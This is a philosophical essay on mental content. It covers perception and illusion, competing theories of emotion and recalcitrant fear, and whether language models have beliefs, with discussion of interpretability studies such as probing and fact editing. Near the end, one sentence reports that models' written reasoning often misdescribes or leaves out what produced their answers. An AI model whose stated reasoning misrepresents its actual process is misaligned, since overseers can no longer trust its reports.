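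By contrast, *In Defense of Perceptual Content* (Schellenberg, 2017) holds that perceiving just is a matter of representing one's environment. *Siegel's Contents*, an essay on Susanna Siegel's book *The Contents of Visual Experience*, says that Siegel is one of the few who argue that experience has such content.

The usual argument starts from illusions. Suppose you look into a mirror without realising it and seem to see a red fish in front of you, when the fish is behind you. It is natural to say your experience is inaccurate. Travis would say only your belief is. Something can mislead you without being inaccurate, as when a car in the driveway makes you wrongly think your neighbour is at home.

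But some illusions, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, seem to persist even when we have no false belief. Brewer argues that the two lines resemble, in ways that matter to vision, a pair of lines that differ in length and distance. He thinks this resemblance can tempt you into a false belief even though nothing is wrong with your experience. This explains why the figure misleads people, but the lines also resemble a pair of equal lines with arrowheads on their ends. It is hard to say why that resemblance doesn't determine how they look without saying that vision represents them as unequal.

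Travis can use this sort of question against his opponents. A white wall in red light looks like a red wall in daylight, but it also looks as a white wall should look in red light. He thinks nothing in the experience determines which of the two it represents. That may be true in some cases, but not in all. We see Kelly's partly sunlit wall as a single colour, although a wall painted in two colours could have sent the same light to our eyes.

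Mach's tile is a further problem for Travis. The look of the tile changes while the tile, the light and Pia's position stay the same. Travis could say that she first takes the tile to be a diamond and then a square. But she may know all along that it is both, so her beliefs about its shape need not change when its look does. If she can take the tile in these two ways without changing her beliefs or using a concept of symmetry, then Travis has only moved Peacocke's protopropositions from the experience to the taking.

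## Are emotions attitudes to propositions?

We can report Tom's fear of his neighbour's dog by saying "Tom fears that the dog will bite him" or "Tom fears the dog". The first report has a complete sentence after "that", as belief reports do, while the second only names an animal. Some emotions fit only the second pattern. It is hard to complete "Tom loves that ..." so that it means the same as "Tom loves Sally". Other reports don't mention anything the feeling is about. Pia may feel low this morning and, if we ask her what about, truthfully answer "Nothing in particular."

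Philosophers call an attitude to a thing, such as Tom's love for Sally, an objectual attitude. If love and fear are objectual, a large part of mental life does not consist of attitudes to propositions. Someone who thinks love and fear are attitudes to propositions will look for a proposition that isn't apparent from the grammar of sentences like "Tom loves Sally".

### Looking for the missing proposition

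This works well for some reports. "Molly desires cake" seems to be short for "Molly desires that she have some cake". If Molly says "I want a cake tomorrow", she already wants the cake, and "tomorrow" is when she wants to have it. This suggests that the sentence contains an unspoken "to have". The linguist Richard Larson has argued that reports like this have a hidden clause. Similarly, "Sara believes Galileo" presumably just means that Sara believes what Galileo says, though it looks like a report of an attitude to a man.

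We can't treat love in this way, since "Tom loves Sally tomorrow" makes no sense and there is no sign of an unspoken verb. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Michelle Montague and Alex Grzankowski among those who think that some attitudes are objectual and not propositional. Cases in which a report and its propositional paraphrase differ in truth value support their view. Suppose "fears the dog" means "fears that the dog will bite someone". Pia is fond of the dog and fears that it will bite someone, because the council would then have it put down, but she isn't afraid of the dog. Tom may be afraid of it even when it is muzzled and behind a fence, without expecting it to do anything in particular. Another proposition is unlikely to help, because someone could usually fear that outcome without being afraid of the dog.

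Love is even harder to paraphrase as an attitude to a proposition. Tom may love that Sally sings in the kitchen, but he could love that about a flatmate he did not love. Loving that Sally exists does not seem to be enough either, since a hospital manager can be delighted that a surgeon exists and feel nothing else for her.

The best reply is that love may be a large package of attitudes, each with its own proposition as its content. Tom, for example, wants Sally to be happy, hopes she will stay, believes she is kind and would be distressed to learn that she was ill. This avoids the counterexamples, because the flatmate and the surgeon inspire only a few of these attitudes. But Tom seems to want Sally to be happy *because* he loves her, and if his love were just the package, it couldn't cause the attitudes in it. A defender of this view can answer that we often explain one attitude by placing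 it in a larger pattern, as Schwitzgebel does with belief. That answer is reasonable, but we can't tell from the grammar whether love is anything more than the pattern.

Prior's puzzle about fearing a proposition was already a reason not to infer the nature of an attitude from the sentence that reports it. It may be more useful to ask what fear involves. One suggestion is that to fear the dog is to take it to be dangerous. This provides a proposition, that the dog is dangerous, and explains why Pia, who doesn't see the dog as a threat to her, isn't afraid of it. Many philosophers of emotion start from this idea but disagree about what "taking" something to be dangerous is.

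### Judging that the spider is dangerous

According to judgementalism, having an emotion is making a judgement. On this view, to be afraid of something is to judge that it is dangerous, and to feel guilty is to judge that one has done something wrong. Some judgementalists think an emotion also requires bodily feelings or other components. Robert Solomon defended judgementalism in the 1970s and Martha Nussbaum defended it in *Upheavals of Thought* (2001), though the idea goes back to the Stoics.

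The appeal of this view is easiest to see with sadness. Deonna and Teroni point out in *In What Sense Are Emotions Evaluations?* that people feel sad about things as different as a death, a failed exam and a melting glacier. In each case, the person sees what happened as a loss. Philosophers call a property that unites an emotion's objects in this way the emotion's formal object. The formal object also gives us a standard for criticising emotions. If Tom is angry about an innocent remark, his anger is inappropriate because the remark wasn't offensive.

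But judging that something is dangerous isn't enough for fear. Deonna and Teroni observe that a person can judge that it is dangerous to live in Tokyo without being afraid of living there. We also say things like "Max was frightened because he had judged the situation to be dangerous", which would be a strange explanation if the fright and the judgement were the same thing.

The most discussed objection to the view that emotions are judgements comes from recalcitrant emotions, which persist even though the person sincerely judges them unfounded. Suppose Tom finds a house spider in the bath. He knows that it can't hurt him and says so, but he sweats and backs out of the room. If his fear is a judgement that the spider is dangerous, he judges both that it is dangerous and that it isn't.

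Tom's situation seems different from holding contradictory beliefs. When people discover that two of their beliefs contradict each other, they normally give one up. If Tom thinks it is Tuesday and Pia shows him on her phone that it is Monday, he stops thinking it is Tuesday. But he can be fully aware that his fear conflicts with his judgement and still be afraid. He isn't undecided about the evidence either. He would let his daughter pick the spider up, which he probably wouldn't do if part of him believed it was dangerous.

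Patricia Greenspan and Robert Roberts have proposed weaker versions of the view. On Roberts's version, Tom only construes the spider as dangerous, without committing himself to the claim that it is. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't seem to explain why Tom wants to run away or why something seems wrong with his fear. A person can imagine that a kitten is a tiger without wanting to run away, and there is nothing wrong with imagining what one knows to be false.

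### The spider and the two lines

Jesse Prinz, Sabine Döring and Christine Tappolet have defended a perceptual theory, on which emotions are experiences of value, much as seeing is an experience of colour and shape. In *The Attitudinalist Challenge to Perceptualism about Emotion*, Milona quotes Döring's example of someone who feels indignant about the harsh punishment of a toddler. It seems to this person that the punishment is unjust, as it seems to someone who sees a cat on a mat that the cat is there.

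On this theory, a recalcitrant emotion resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion. The two lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, and the spider still seems dangerous to Tom. Most philosophers, though not Byrne, would say that neither person has contradictory beliefs.

Prinz tries to explain how a pounding heart could be an experience of danger. He argues that each emotion is a perception of its own complex pattern of bodily changes. This pattern signals danger, loss or some other value because it reliably occurs when that value is present and has the function of signalling it. He compares it to the beep of a car's radar detector, which represents nearby police radar without describing it. *The Non-Arbitrary Link between Feeling and Value* objects that the beep could just as well have stood for anything else, even the absence of radar, whereas feelings seem naturally suited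 to what they represent. Prinz's account does not easily explain why it would be very strange for a creature to experience beauty through the feeling we call disgust.

Emotions, unlike perceptions, can also be about things that are not in front of us, as when Michelle hopes that Darwinism is true. They also depend on other mental states, which Deonna and Teroni call their cognitive bases. Tom has to see the spider, or at least believe that it is there, before he can be afraid of it, while nobody needs a prior awareness of a tomato to see that it is red. A defender of the perceptual theory could use "perception" broadly enough to cover all this, but the broader the word becomes, the less we learn about emotions from the comparison.

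Bennett Helm raised a more direct objection to the comparison with illusions. It isn't irrational that a stick half under water looks bent to people who know it is straight, but Tom's fear does seem irrational. Grzankowski, in *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions*, describes this as a rational pressure between the fear and the judgement that only goes away if one of them changes. Somebody who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines is under no such pressure to stop seeing them as unequal.

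Tappolet, in *Emotions Inside Out*, replies that this difference arises because we can reshape our emotional dispositions. Tom can learn not to be afraid of spiders, but nobody can learn to see the lines as equal. So it makes sense to criticise Tom's fear, even if it is as involuntary as the illusion.

This explains why criticising Tom can have a point, but not why he deserves it. Many people could train themselves to hear when a note is slightly flat, but they aren't irrational if they never do. Tom has a reason to change his fear only if something is already wrong with it. And if he tried every available therapy and none worked, it seems that on Tappolet's account his fear would stop being irrational, although it would conflict with his judgement exactly as before.

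Michael Brady has suggested that the fault in recalcitrant emotions is a misuse of attention. Tom's fear keeps him watching the spider for signs of danger although he has concluded that it is harmless, so by his own standards he is wasting his attention. This is plausible for fear, but disgust and boredom can also be recalcitrant, and disgust often makes people look away, while boredom lets their minds wander.

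### Could Tom believe it after all?

A judgementalist can easily explain why Tom is irrational, but judgementalism seemed to make him *too* irrational. Grzankowski (2017), in *The real trouble with recalcitrant emotions*, argues that judgementalists can hold that being angry with Sam requires believing that Sam has wronged you, without treating everyone with a recalcitrant emotion as wildly irrational.

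One way to develop such a defence is to say that a person can hold contradictory beliefs without ever combining them in a single thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view of this kind, associated with David Lewis and Andy Egan, on which people have separate stores of beliefs that become active in different situations. Tom may rely on what he has read when he talks about spiders at dinner, and on an older belief when he is in the bathroom. New information might reach only the first store, which would explain why reading about spiders hasn't cured him.

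But Tom can say "I know it's harmless" while he backs out of the bathroom, so both beliefs would have to be active at once. He also doesn't do most of what we would expect of someone who thought the spider was dangerous. He wouldn't warn his guests about it or call a doctor if it bit him. On Schwitzgebel's account of belief, he has only a few of the dispositions that go with believing that it is dangerous.

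Tamar Gendler describes such cases differently. Visitors who step onto the glass Skywalk at the Grand Canyon may tremble and grip the handrail although they firmly believe it is safe. She says they have an "alief" that it is unsafe, an automatic, associative state that doesn't respond to reasons. This fits Tom's behaviour well. But if his alief is neither rational nor irrational, we again need to explain what is wrong with his fear.

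In *Fiction, Emotion, and Recalcitrance*, Friend and Grzankowski compare recalcitrant emotions with emotions about fiction. Pia may be afraid of a monster in a film, although she knows there is no monster. Her fear conflicts with what she believes, just as Tom's does, but nobody thinks she ought to resolve the conflict. They propose that the norm requiring emotions to be correct is suspended while an emotion is confined to what a person is imagining. If Pia were still too frightened to go down to her cellar the next day, the norm would presumably apply again.

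If this is right, Tom's fear can be irrational even if it isn't a belief, as long as fear has a standard of correctness and Tom thinks his fear doesn't meet it. Defenders of the perceptual theory could accept this too, but they would have to explain why it is irrational to have an emotion we know is incorrect and not irrational to have a visual experience we know is incorrect.

### Does fear require the concept of danger?

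Tappolet argues that Tom's fear represents the spider as dangerous, or "fearsome", nonconceptually, so he doesn't need that concept to be afraid. This claim is separate from the perceptual theory of emotions. One could agree with McDowell that perception is conceptual and hold that emotions are perceptions with conceptual content. One could also deny that emotions are perceptions, because they have cognitive bases, and still hold that their content is nonconceptual. Tappolet has since taken this second position.

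Tappolet's claim covers only the evaluation in an emotion. To fear that her bank will fail, Pia needs the concept BANK, because the belief on which her fear is based requires it. But she might not need the concept DANGEROUS. Tappolet also restricts her argument to basic emotions such as fear, anger and disgust, and leaves open whether it applies to indignation or pride.

She thinks that most of the arguments about perception carry over to emotions. Pia could distinguish more shades of red than she had concepts for, and people can likewise feel many more degrees of fear than they can name with words like "scary" and "horrifying". Fear doesn't come in units either. A furious bull is more frightening than a placid cow and less frightening than a dozen furious bulls, but nobody feels afraid of it to the extent of forty "fearsomies". And children seem to learn the concept DISGUSTING partly by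 feeling disgust, which they couldn't do if they needed the concept first. (She is less sure about Crane's argument from the waterfall, because it isn't clear that anyone can fear something as both dangerous and not dangerous. We may be attracted to something that also frightens us, but this only requires it to have two different features.)

Her most distinctive argument uses Jacob Beck's work on how animals represent numbers. Pigeons can tell that 38 pecks are fewer than 47 and that 40 are fewer than 50, but they can't tell 38 from 40. They can tell two numbers apart only when the smaller is at most about nine-tenths of the larger. According to the generality constraint, a creature that could *think* that 38 is less than 47 and that 40 is less than 50 could also think that 38 is less than 40. Beck concludes that pigeons represent numbers in another way, with something like a rate of neural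 firing that rises with the number.

Tappolet imagines that human disgust has the same limit and that we could score four cheeses for how disgusting they are:

| Comparison | Ratio of the scores | Could disgust distinguish them? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese A (40) and cheese B (50) | 0.80 | Yes |
| Cheese C (38) and cheese D (47) | 0.81 | Yes |
| Cheese C (38) and cheese A (40) | 0.95 | No |

A person could then feel that A is less disgusting than B and that C is less disgusting than D, but not that C is less disgusting than A. The scores are invented, and she acknowledges that nobody has tested whether disgust works like this.

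One could object that no single feeling of disgust represents one cheese as *less* disgusting than another. Tappolet answers that we can make comparisons without judgements, as when a skier chooses between two slopes because one attracts her more. But the skier may have two feelings of different strengths, neither of which has a comparison as its content. It also isn't clear that failing to distinguish two things shows that we can't think of them as different. People often can't see which of two jars contains more beans, but they can easily think that the left one does. The argument is stronger for pigeons, which show no sign of having thoughts that go beyond what they can distinguish.

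If emotions have nonconceptual content, McDowell's question about perception applies to them too. Suppose Pia is afraid of an approaching storm and judges that it is dangerous. Her fear seems to give her some reason for this judgement. Tappolet borrows Cahen's suggestion that we can specify a nonconceptual content partly by what the person finds it immediately compelling to do. When Pia is afraid, she finds it compelling to take shelter and, once she has the concept of danger, to judge that the storm is dangerous. Tappolet admits that this account needs more work, because finding something compelling isn't obviously the same as having a reason for it. Tom, for example, finds it compelling to leave the bathroom, but he may have no reason to.

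### Can the attitude do the evaluating?

Judgementalists and perceptual theorists agree that fear represents its object as dangerous. Deonna and Teroni disagree, because they think fear involves danger through its attitude rather than its content. They compare belief with supposition. One person may believe that John speaks Swahili while another supposes it. The content is the same, but the belief is correct only if John does speak Swahili, while the supposition requires only that he might speak it. The believer doesn't have to think about truth, because truth matters to the correctness of a belief through the kind of attitude belief is.

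They think that emotions work in the same way:

| State | What it represents | When it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that John speaks Swahili | John's speaking Swahili | If it is true |
| Supposition that John speaks Swahili | John's speaking Swahili | If it is possible |
| Fear of the neighbour | The neighbour | If the neighbour is dangerous |
| Anger at the neighbour | The neighbour | If the neighbour is offensive |

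This fits the way we ordinarily talk. If a remark amuses Maria and irritates Michelle, we naturally say that they have different attitudes to the same remark. On the perceptual theory, they have the same attitude, but Maria experiences the remark as funny and Michelle experiences it as offensive. Milona replies that the perceptual theorist can distinguish fear from anger by their content, as we can plausibly distinguish seeing from hearing by theirs. But it is doubtful that the senses differ only in content. Martinis objected to a similar view on the grounds that a ball can look the same shape as it feels.

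Deonna and Teroni also have to explain what makes fear the attitude that is correct only towards dangerous things. They hold that an emotion is a feeling of one's body being ready to act towards something. In fear, the body is ready to flee, freeze or strike first. In anger it is ready to retaliate, and in shame to disappear from other people's sight. On this view, Tom feels his whole body, not just his racing heart, taking up a stance towards the dog, and this stance is correct only if the dog is dangerous.

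The stance is hard to describe precisely enough. Readiness to get away doesn't distinguish fear, since people also feel ready to get away from a bad smell or a dull guest. Deonna and Teroni describe fear as readiness to reduce an object's impact, but someone who holds his nose is also reducing the impact of a smell. If we add that the impact must seem harmful, danger seems to be part of the content again. It is also hard to say what the body is ready to do in some other emotions. Tappolet mentions awe, joy and admiration as emotions that have no necessary tie to a particular type of action.

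The attitudinal theory does offer an attractive answer to the question about grammar, because it holds that an emotion takes its content from its cognitive basis. If Pia conjectures that the stock market will crash and is afraid on that basis, her fear has a proposition as its content. If Tom is afraid of a dog he sees, his fear has whatever kind of content seeing has. If Burge is right, that content is more like "that large dog" than like a sentence. Reports using "fears that" and "fears the dog" can then both be accurate.

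The theory can also explain degrees of fear differently. One person can be more confident than another that it will rain, although both believe the same proposition, because confidence belongs to the attitude. If the intensity of fear works the same way, the fact that it varies more finely than our concepts doesn't show that fear has nonconceptual content.

### Rewiring the fear of spiders

Tom's fear conflicts with his judgement, and it is also hard to change. In *Emotions as Transitions*, Grzankowski (2023) argues that neither judgementalism nor the perceptual theory explains well why the fear is so hard to change.

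Some emotions disappear as soon as we learn or remember a fact. Grzankowski describes someone who wakes in a panic about an exam, remembers that it is a week away and calms down immediately. Others persist whatever we know, as illusions do. But many change gradually through practice. Therapists treat the fear of spiders by having people spend time near spiders under controlled conditions, and a friend of Grzankowski's who could hardly bear to be in the house with a spider learned to carry them outside with a cup and a piece of paper. This is more like learning a skill than learning a fact. Beliefs about the day of the week and visual illusions don't usually change this way.

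He proposes that an emotion is a transition from perceptions and beliefs to desires, judgements and bodily changes, rather than another representation. He illustrates this with a simple machine that contains an AND chip. Given "true" and "false", it produces "false". To make it produce "true", we can either give it a different input or replace the AND chip with an OR chip. Remembering the date of the exam is like changing the input to fear, while therapy is like replacing the chip, because it changes the transition itself.

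Carroll's story about the tortoise already suggested that a mind needs more than representations. Grzankowski thinks Tom's fear is about the spider only because its causes and effects are about the spider. A perception of the spider causes the fear, and the fear causes a desire to get away from the spider. He thinks fear can still be fitting or unfitting, since we also evaluate inferences and actions. It is fitting, for example, to hug a friend at the station but not a stranger on the train.

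This explains well why therapy takes practice, but gradual change doesn't prove that emotions aren't representations. A wine taster's experience of wine also changes through practice, and most philosophers would say the change is partly in how the wine tastes to her.

### A baby, a rabbit and a kite

Babies and many animals seem to feel fear, although it is doubtful that they have a concept of danger. Suppose a baby screams when the neighbour's dog barks at her. The theories differ in how much they require of her:

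| Theory | What her fear is | What she needs in order to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgementalism | A judgement that the dog is dangerous | The concept of danger and the ability to judge |
| Perceptual theory | An experience of the dog as dangerous | An ability to experience danger, usually without the concept |
| Attitudinal theory | A felt bodily stance towards the dog | Some awareness of the dog and of her body's readiness to act |
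| Transition theory | A process that leads from perceiving the dog to wanting to get away | Perceptions and desires connected in the right way |

Deonna and Teroni argue that judging involves committing oneself to the truth of a proposition, which seems to require being able to withhold judgement when the evidence is poor. They also think having a concept requires understanding some of its connections to other concepts. It would be surprising if the baby could do any of this. A judgementalist could deny that she is afraid, or say that her fear is a different kind of state from an adult's, but neither answer is very appealing.

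The judgementalist could also say that judgement requires less. Byrne thought that even bees have beliefs and concepts, and if he is right, a baby might be able to judge that a dog is dangerous. Tappolet herself warns that the more we learn about animals, the less obvious it is that they lack complex cognitive abilities. Chickadees, for example, build their calls from four basic elements that always come in the same order. So babies and animals don't refute judgementalism on their own, but they do make it depend on a much less demanding notion of judgement than one that requires weighing reasons.

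They are also little help in choosing between the other theories. John Deigh distinguishes having a concept of a property from being *sensible* of it, which is being able to detect it and tell things that have it from things that don't. A rabbit that runs from hawks but not from pigeons may be sensible of danger without being able to think that anything is dangerous. Suppose it runs from a kite shaped like a hawk. The perceptual and attitudinal theories are both compatible with this behaviour, but they describe the rabbit's fear differently. On the perceptual theory, the fear misrepresents the kite as dangerous. On the attitudinal theory, the fear doesn't represent danger at all, but is still incorrect because the kite isn't dangerous.

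### Feeling low

Pia's low mood raises a different problem, because it doesn't seem to be about the kitchen, her job or anything else. Some philosophers accept that moods aren't about anything. If they are right, a mood is neither a propositional attitude nor an objectual one. Others think a mood is about things in general. When Pia is low, the weather, her work and the unwashed cup in the sink may all seem slightly hopeless. Mauro Rossi has extended the perceptual theory to moods.

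On a judgementalist account, Pia would presumably have to judge that things in general are bad. But she may sincerely say that her life is going well and that she just feels low, so moods can apparently be recalcitrant too. On the attitudinal theory, emotions take their content from a perception or a belief. If nothing in particular has made Pia feel low, it isn't clear where the content of her mood could come from.

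If Pia is like Grzankowski's machine, a mood could instead be a temporary change in her wiring, so that for a few hours almost anything she notices makes her a little sad. Each moment of sadness would be about something, such as the cup, but the mood itself wouldn't have to be. This would explain why a night's sleep can cure it without changing her mind about anything. But Pia may feel low as soon as she wakes up, before she has noticed anything to be sad about, so her mood seems to be more than a readiness to become sad.

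## Do AI systems have beliefs or other states with content?

Suppose Pia asks a chatbot for the capital of France and it answers "Paris". It gives the same answer when she rewords the question, asks in French or insists that the capital is Lyon. It is harder to deny that the chatbot has beliefs than it was with the chess program with the early queen, which could only play chess. The chatbot can also draw conclusions from its answer, correct Tom's geography homework and plan a trip.

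Millière (2026) traces disputes about such systems to deep philosophical disagreements about language and cognition. This seems right for belief. Pia and a sceptic could agree about everything the chatbot does and still disagree about whether it believes anything, because they hold different theories of belief.

The chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The model's weights, the strengths of the connections between its units, store what it has learned and normally stay fixed while people use it. Its activations, the units' levels of activity, change with every token.

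### Does it believe that Paris is the capital?

On Fodor's theory, a belief can cause something only through an explicit representation. Nobody has found a sentence about Paris written in a model's weights, and the same weights help to produce many other answers. But a model's recall of a fact can depend on a more local part of the network than one might expect. Chalmers describes a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They scrambled the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought the answer back. Apart from the last step before the output, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. When researchers adjusted that layer so that the model answered "Rome", it also produced advice to fly to Rome to see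 the tower.

The edit only partly resembles rewriting a belief, because the edited model did not mention the Eiffel Tower when given the prompt "Rome has a tower called". Dennett's Tom had a similar problem when a scientist inserted a single sentence about a brother in Cleveland. The model does better than Tom because it draws some of the right conclusions, but it is doubtful that the researchers found a separate item that means the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

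Fodor could instead look at the model's activations while it answers. Chalmers thinks that language models arguably have structured representations of facts, such as that Biden is president, although they compute with units that don't individually represent anything. If so, the model might explicitly represent that Paris is the capital when Pia asks, but not by Fodor's kind of symbolic computation.

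On dispositional theories, whether a model has beliefs depends on what it would do. According to Robert Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. The chatbot has many of the right dispositions, but this account also requires desires. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) doubt that a language model by itself has desires stable enough to make it an agent. On Schwitzgebel's account, believing that Paris is the capital of France also involves being disposed to feel surprised on learning otherwise, so a chatbot that felt nothing would be an in-between case at best.

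Dennett's intentional stance most clearly supports the view that AI systems have beliefs. Suppose a tourist asks a chatbot where to go to see the French capital. Pia can predict its answer by assuming that it believes the capital is Paris and wants to help. Dennett would say the chatbot has this belief whether or not anything in its weights corresponds to it.

### English sentences in a file

Some AI systems do store sentences. A language agent combines a language model with a program that keeps records in English and feeds them back to the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. The program records what each agent observes in a "memory stream". The language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day, which also goes into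 the memory stream. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that these agents have beliefs and desires on nearly every leading theory. The goal of holding a party explains a long series of conversations that would otherwise have little in common, which should satisfy Dennett. The agents also seem to meet Fodor's conditions, since the sentences in their files can be true or false, affect what the agents do, and mostly interact as beliefs and desires should. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agents have a language of thought, and that it is English.

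That conclusion doesn't yet follow. Dennett had a sentence about Balzac in his head without believing it, so we need to know how an agent uses the sentences in its file. If the file contains "The capital of France is Lyon", but the underlying model keeps sending people to Paris when asked for the capital, the sentence is more like a line in a notebook that its owner ignores. Even when the agent acts on a sentence, the language model has to interpret it, and we still need to explain how. Bradley objects in *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* (2025) that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents give us reason to doubt that they have beliefs and desires.

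### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers proposes that we can study what AI systems represent without first deciding whether they have minds. He uses a broader notion, generalized propositional attitudes, which can belong to things without minds and can have content that isn't structured like a sentence. A mouse's inner map of its surroundings counts, and so does the state of a thermostat that registers 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal.

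In this wider sense of "attitude", we can easily say that Pia's chatbot represents Paris as the capital of France. But a thermostat has attitudes in this sense too, so that doesn't settle whether the chatbot *believes* it. The wider notion is useful because it lets researchers ask more specific questions. For example, they can ask whether a system represents an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about, which would be important to know whatever they think about minds.

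Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for the attempt to answer such questions from a system's internal workings. He suggests that a neural network's weights encode its dispositional attitudes and its activations encode its occurrent attitudes. On this view, the weights encode that Paris is the capital all day, and the activations encode it when Pia asks. His long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. In his example, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, adopts that move as a goal and makes it.

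A system may have infinitely many attitudes, as people seem to, so Chalmers suggests logging only the active or important ones, or searching for particular ones on request.

Existing methods are better at finding concepts than propositions. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a second network to redescribe the activations of a Claude model, using up to 34 million units, of which only about a hundred were active at a time. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when the researchers amplified the corresponding activity, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively. But knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to know what a system is representing. If KILL and HUMANS are both active, the system might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

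Jiahai Feng and colleagues tried to recover whole propositions from a network. They trained one detector to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name the network had linked to which country. From "Greg" and "Italy" they could work out that the network represented Greg as living in Italy. The method only works for kinds of proposition that the researchers have chosen beforehand. Some models write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before answering, but these sentences often misdescribe or leave out what led to the answer, so they are not a reliable log of the model's thoughts.

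### Reading an Othello board

In Othello, players place black and white tiles on a board of 64 squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on lists of moves, without showing it a board, and tested whether it kept track of where the tiles were. They used probes, which are simple programs trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. For example, a probe might learn to distinguish positions with a black tile on e4 from positions with a white one there.

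Suppose, to simplify greatly, that only two units matter for e4, and that the probe subtracts the second activation from the first. A positive result means a black tile and a negative one means a white tile. If the activations are 3 and 1, the probe gives

3 − 1 = 2

and reports a black tile. But the network might not use this information, just as a doctor might overlook a symptom that is plain to see. The researchers therefore also intervened. In our example, they would change the activations to 1 and 3, so that the probe gives −2, and see what the network did next. After such changes, the network chose moves that suited a white tile on e4.

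Chalmers connects these two steps with the many theories on which a state's content depends on what it carries information about, how the system uses it, or both. A probe tests whether the network carries information about the board, and an intervention tests whether it uses that information. Passing both tests is good evidence that the network represents the board.

Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that very simple probes work well if they test whether a tile belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. So the network seems to represent the board from that player's point of view. This representation is a little like Peacocke's scenarios, which are centred on the perceiver.

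These experiments don't show whether the network's representation of the board is more like a map or a list of statements. Researchers use each probe to answer a question such as "Is there a black tile on e4?", so 64 probes produce a list of 64 short statements, whatever the format of the representation. We could get the same sort of list from a photograph of the board. Researchers can also change one tile without disturbing the others, but this is possible with both lists and maps. To learn about the format, they would have to find out how the network combines the information about different squares.

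### Kidneys, werewolves and one hidden number

We can also test for beliefs by looking only at behavior. If Tom thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, we expect him to say that rain is likely, take an umbrella and accept an even bet on it. A single degree of belief explains all three. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether one hidden number could similarly explain the behavior of nine language models.

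They gave the models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, and two asked it to choose from five levels of likelihood. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient for the disease.

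One of the decision prompts gave no special instructions. The other twelve described the same four choices in three ways:

| Act if the probability is at least | Bet: points won if right (1 point lost if wrong) | Cost of missing a real case, compared with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 times |
| 20% | 4 | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 | 9 times |
| 5% | 19 | 19 times |

The prompts in each row should lead to the same decision if the model just wants the best average result. Take the bet that wins 4 points. If the probability that the patient has the disease is *p*, the average gain is

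4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1

which is positive only if *p* is above 20%.

Smolin and Wilder used some of the cases to estimate how each answer depended on the hidden number, requiring that a higher number always make a model more likely to act. In new cases, they estimated the number from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then estimated it from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put two cases with different answers in the right order about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, using only the single probability they stated gave over 90% of the improvement over guessing that using all the other answers gave.

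Weaker models were less consistent. They often needed a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as a bet, though Smolin and Wilder note that this could be caution rather than a mistake. The strongest models hardly showed such effects. Their decisions also remained predictable in areas and types of prompt that were not used to fit the statistical model.

Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have shown that language models really have beliefs, and they accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny this. A programmer could write a simple formula that estimates the risk of kidney disease from a patient's age and medical history, then compares the estimate with whatever threshold the user enters. Its answers would be consistent, but nobody would say that it *believed* the patient was ill. Like a thermostat, it is easy to predict from its design. The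 language models' results are more impressive because the same system handles patients, werewolves and experiments, and nobody wrote it a formula for any of them.

The experiment also bears on what exactly has the belief. In a further test, two of the models wrote five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each area. The experimenters then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which reasoning it had just written. So a model can reach a judgement in one conversation that it doesn't reach in another. This fits Chalmers's distinction, since the weights are the same in both conversations but the activations differ.

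### Unstable answers, water and feelings

Many people deny that chatbots have beliefs because their answers are unreliable. Chalmers replies that people are often wrong too. If a model consistently gives the same wrong answer, that suggests a false belief rather than no belief. If its answer changes with the wording of the question, it may have no settled belief about that question, much as Schwitzgebel says of people who are in between believing something and not believing it. This reply seems right, so we should ask about each belief separately. A model could believe that Paris is the capital of France and have no view about the capital of a medieval duchy, even if it confidently names one.

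A related objection is that language models learn to predict words, not to say what is true. But developers usually give them further training that rewards true answers, and Chalmers adds that accurate beliefs about the world may help with predicting words anyway. The second point is plausible for Paris, since most texts are right about it, but less plausible where most texts repeat a myth, because a good predictor would repeat it too.

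The objection from grounding is that a system trained on text has no contact with what the text is about. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves just like water but isn't H₂O. Someone there exactly like Pia would use "water" for that liquid, so what Pia's word refers to depends partly on her surroundings. If a model has never had contact with water or Paris, it is hard to see how its states could be about them.

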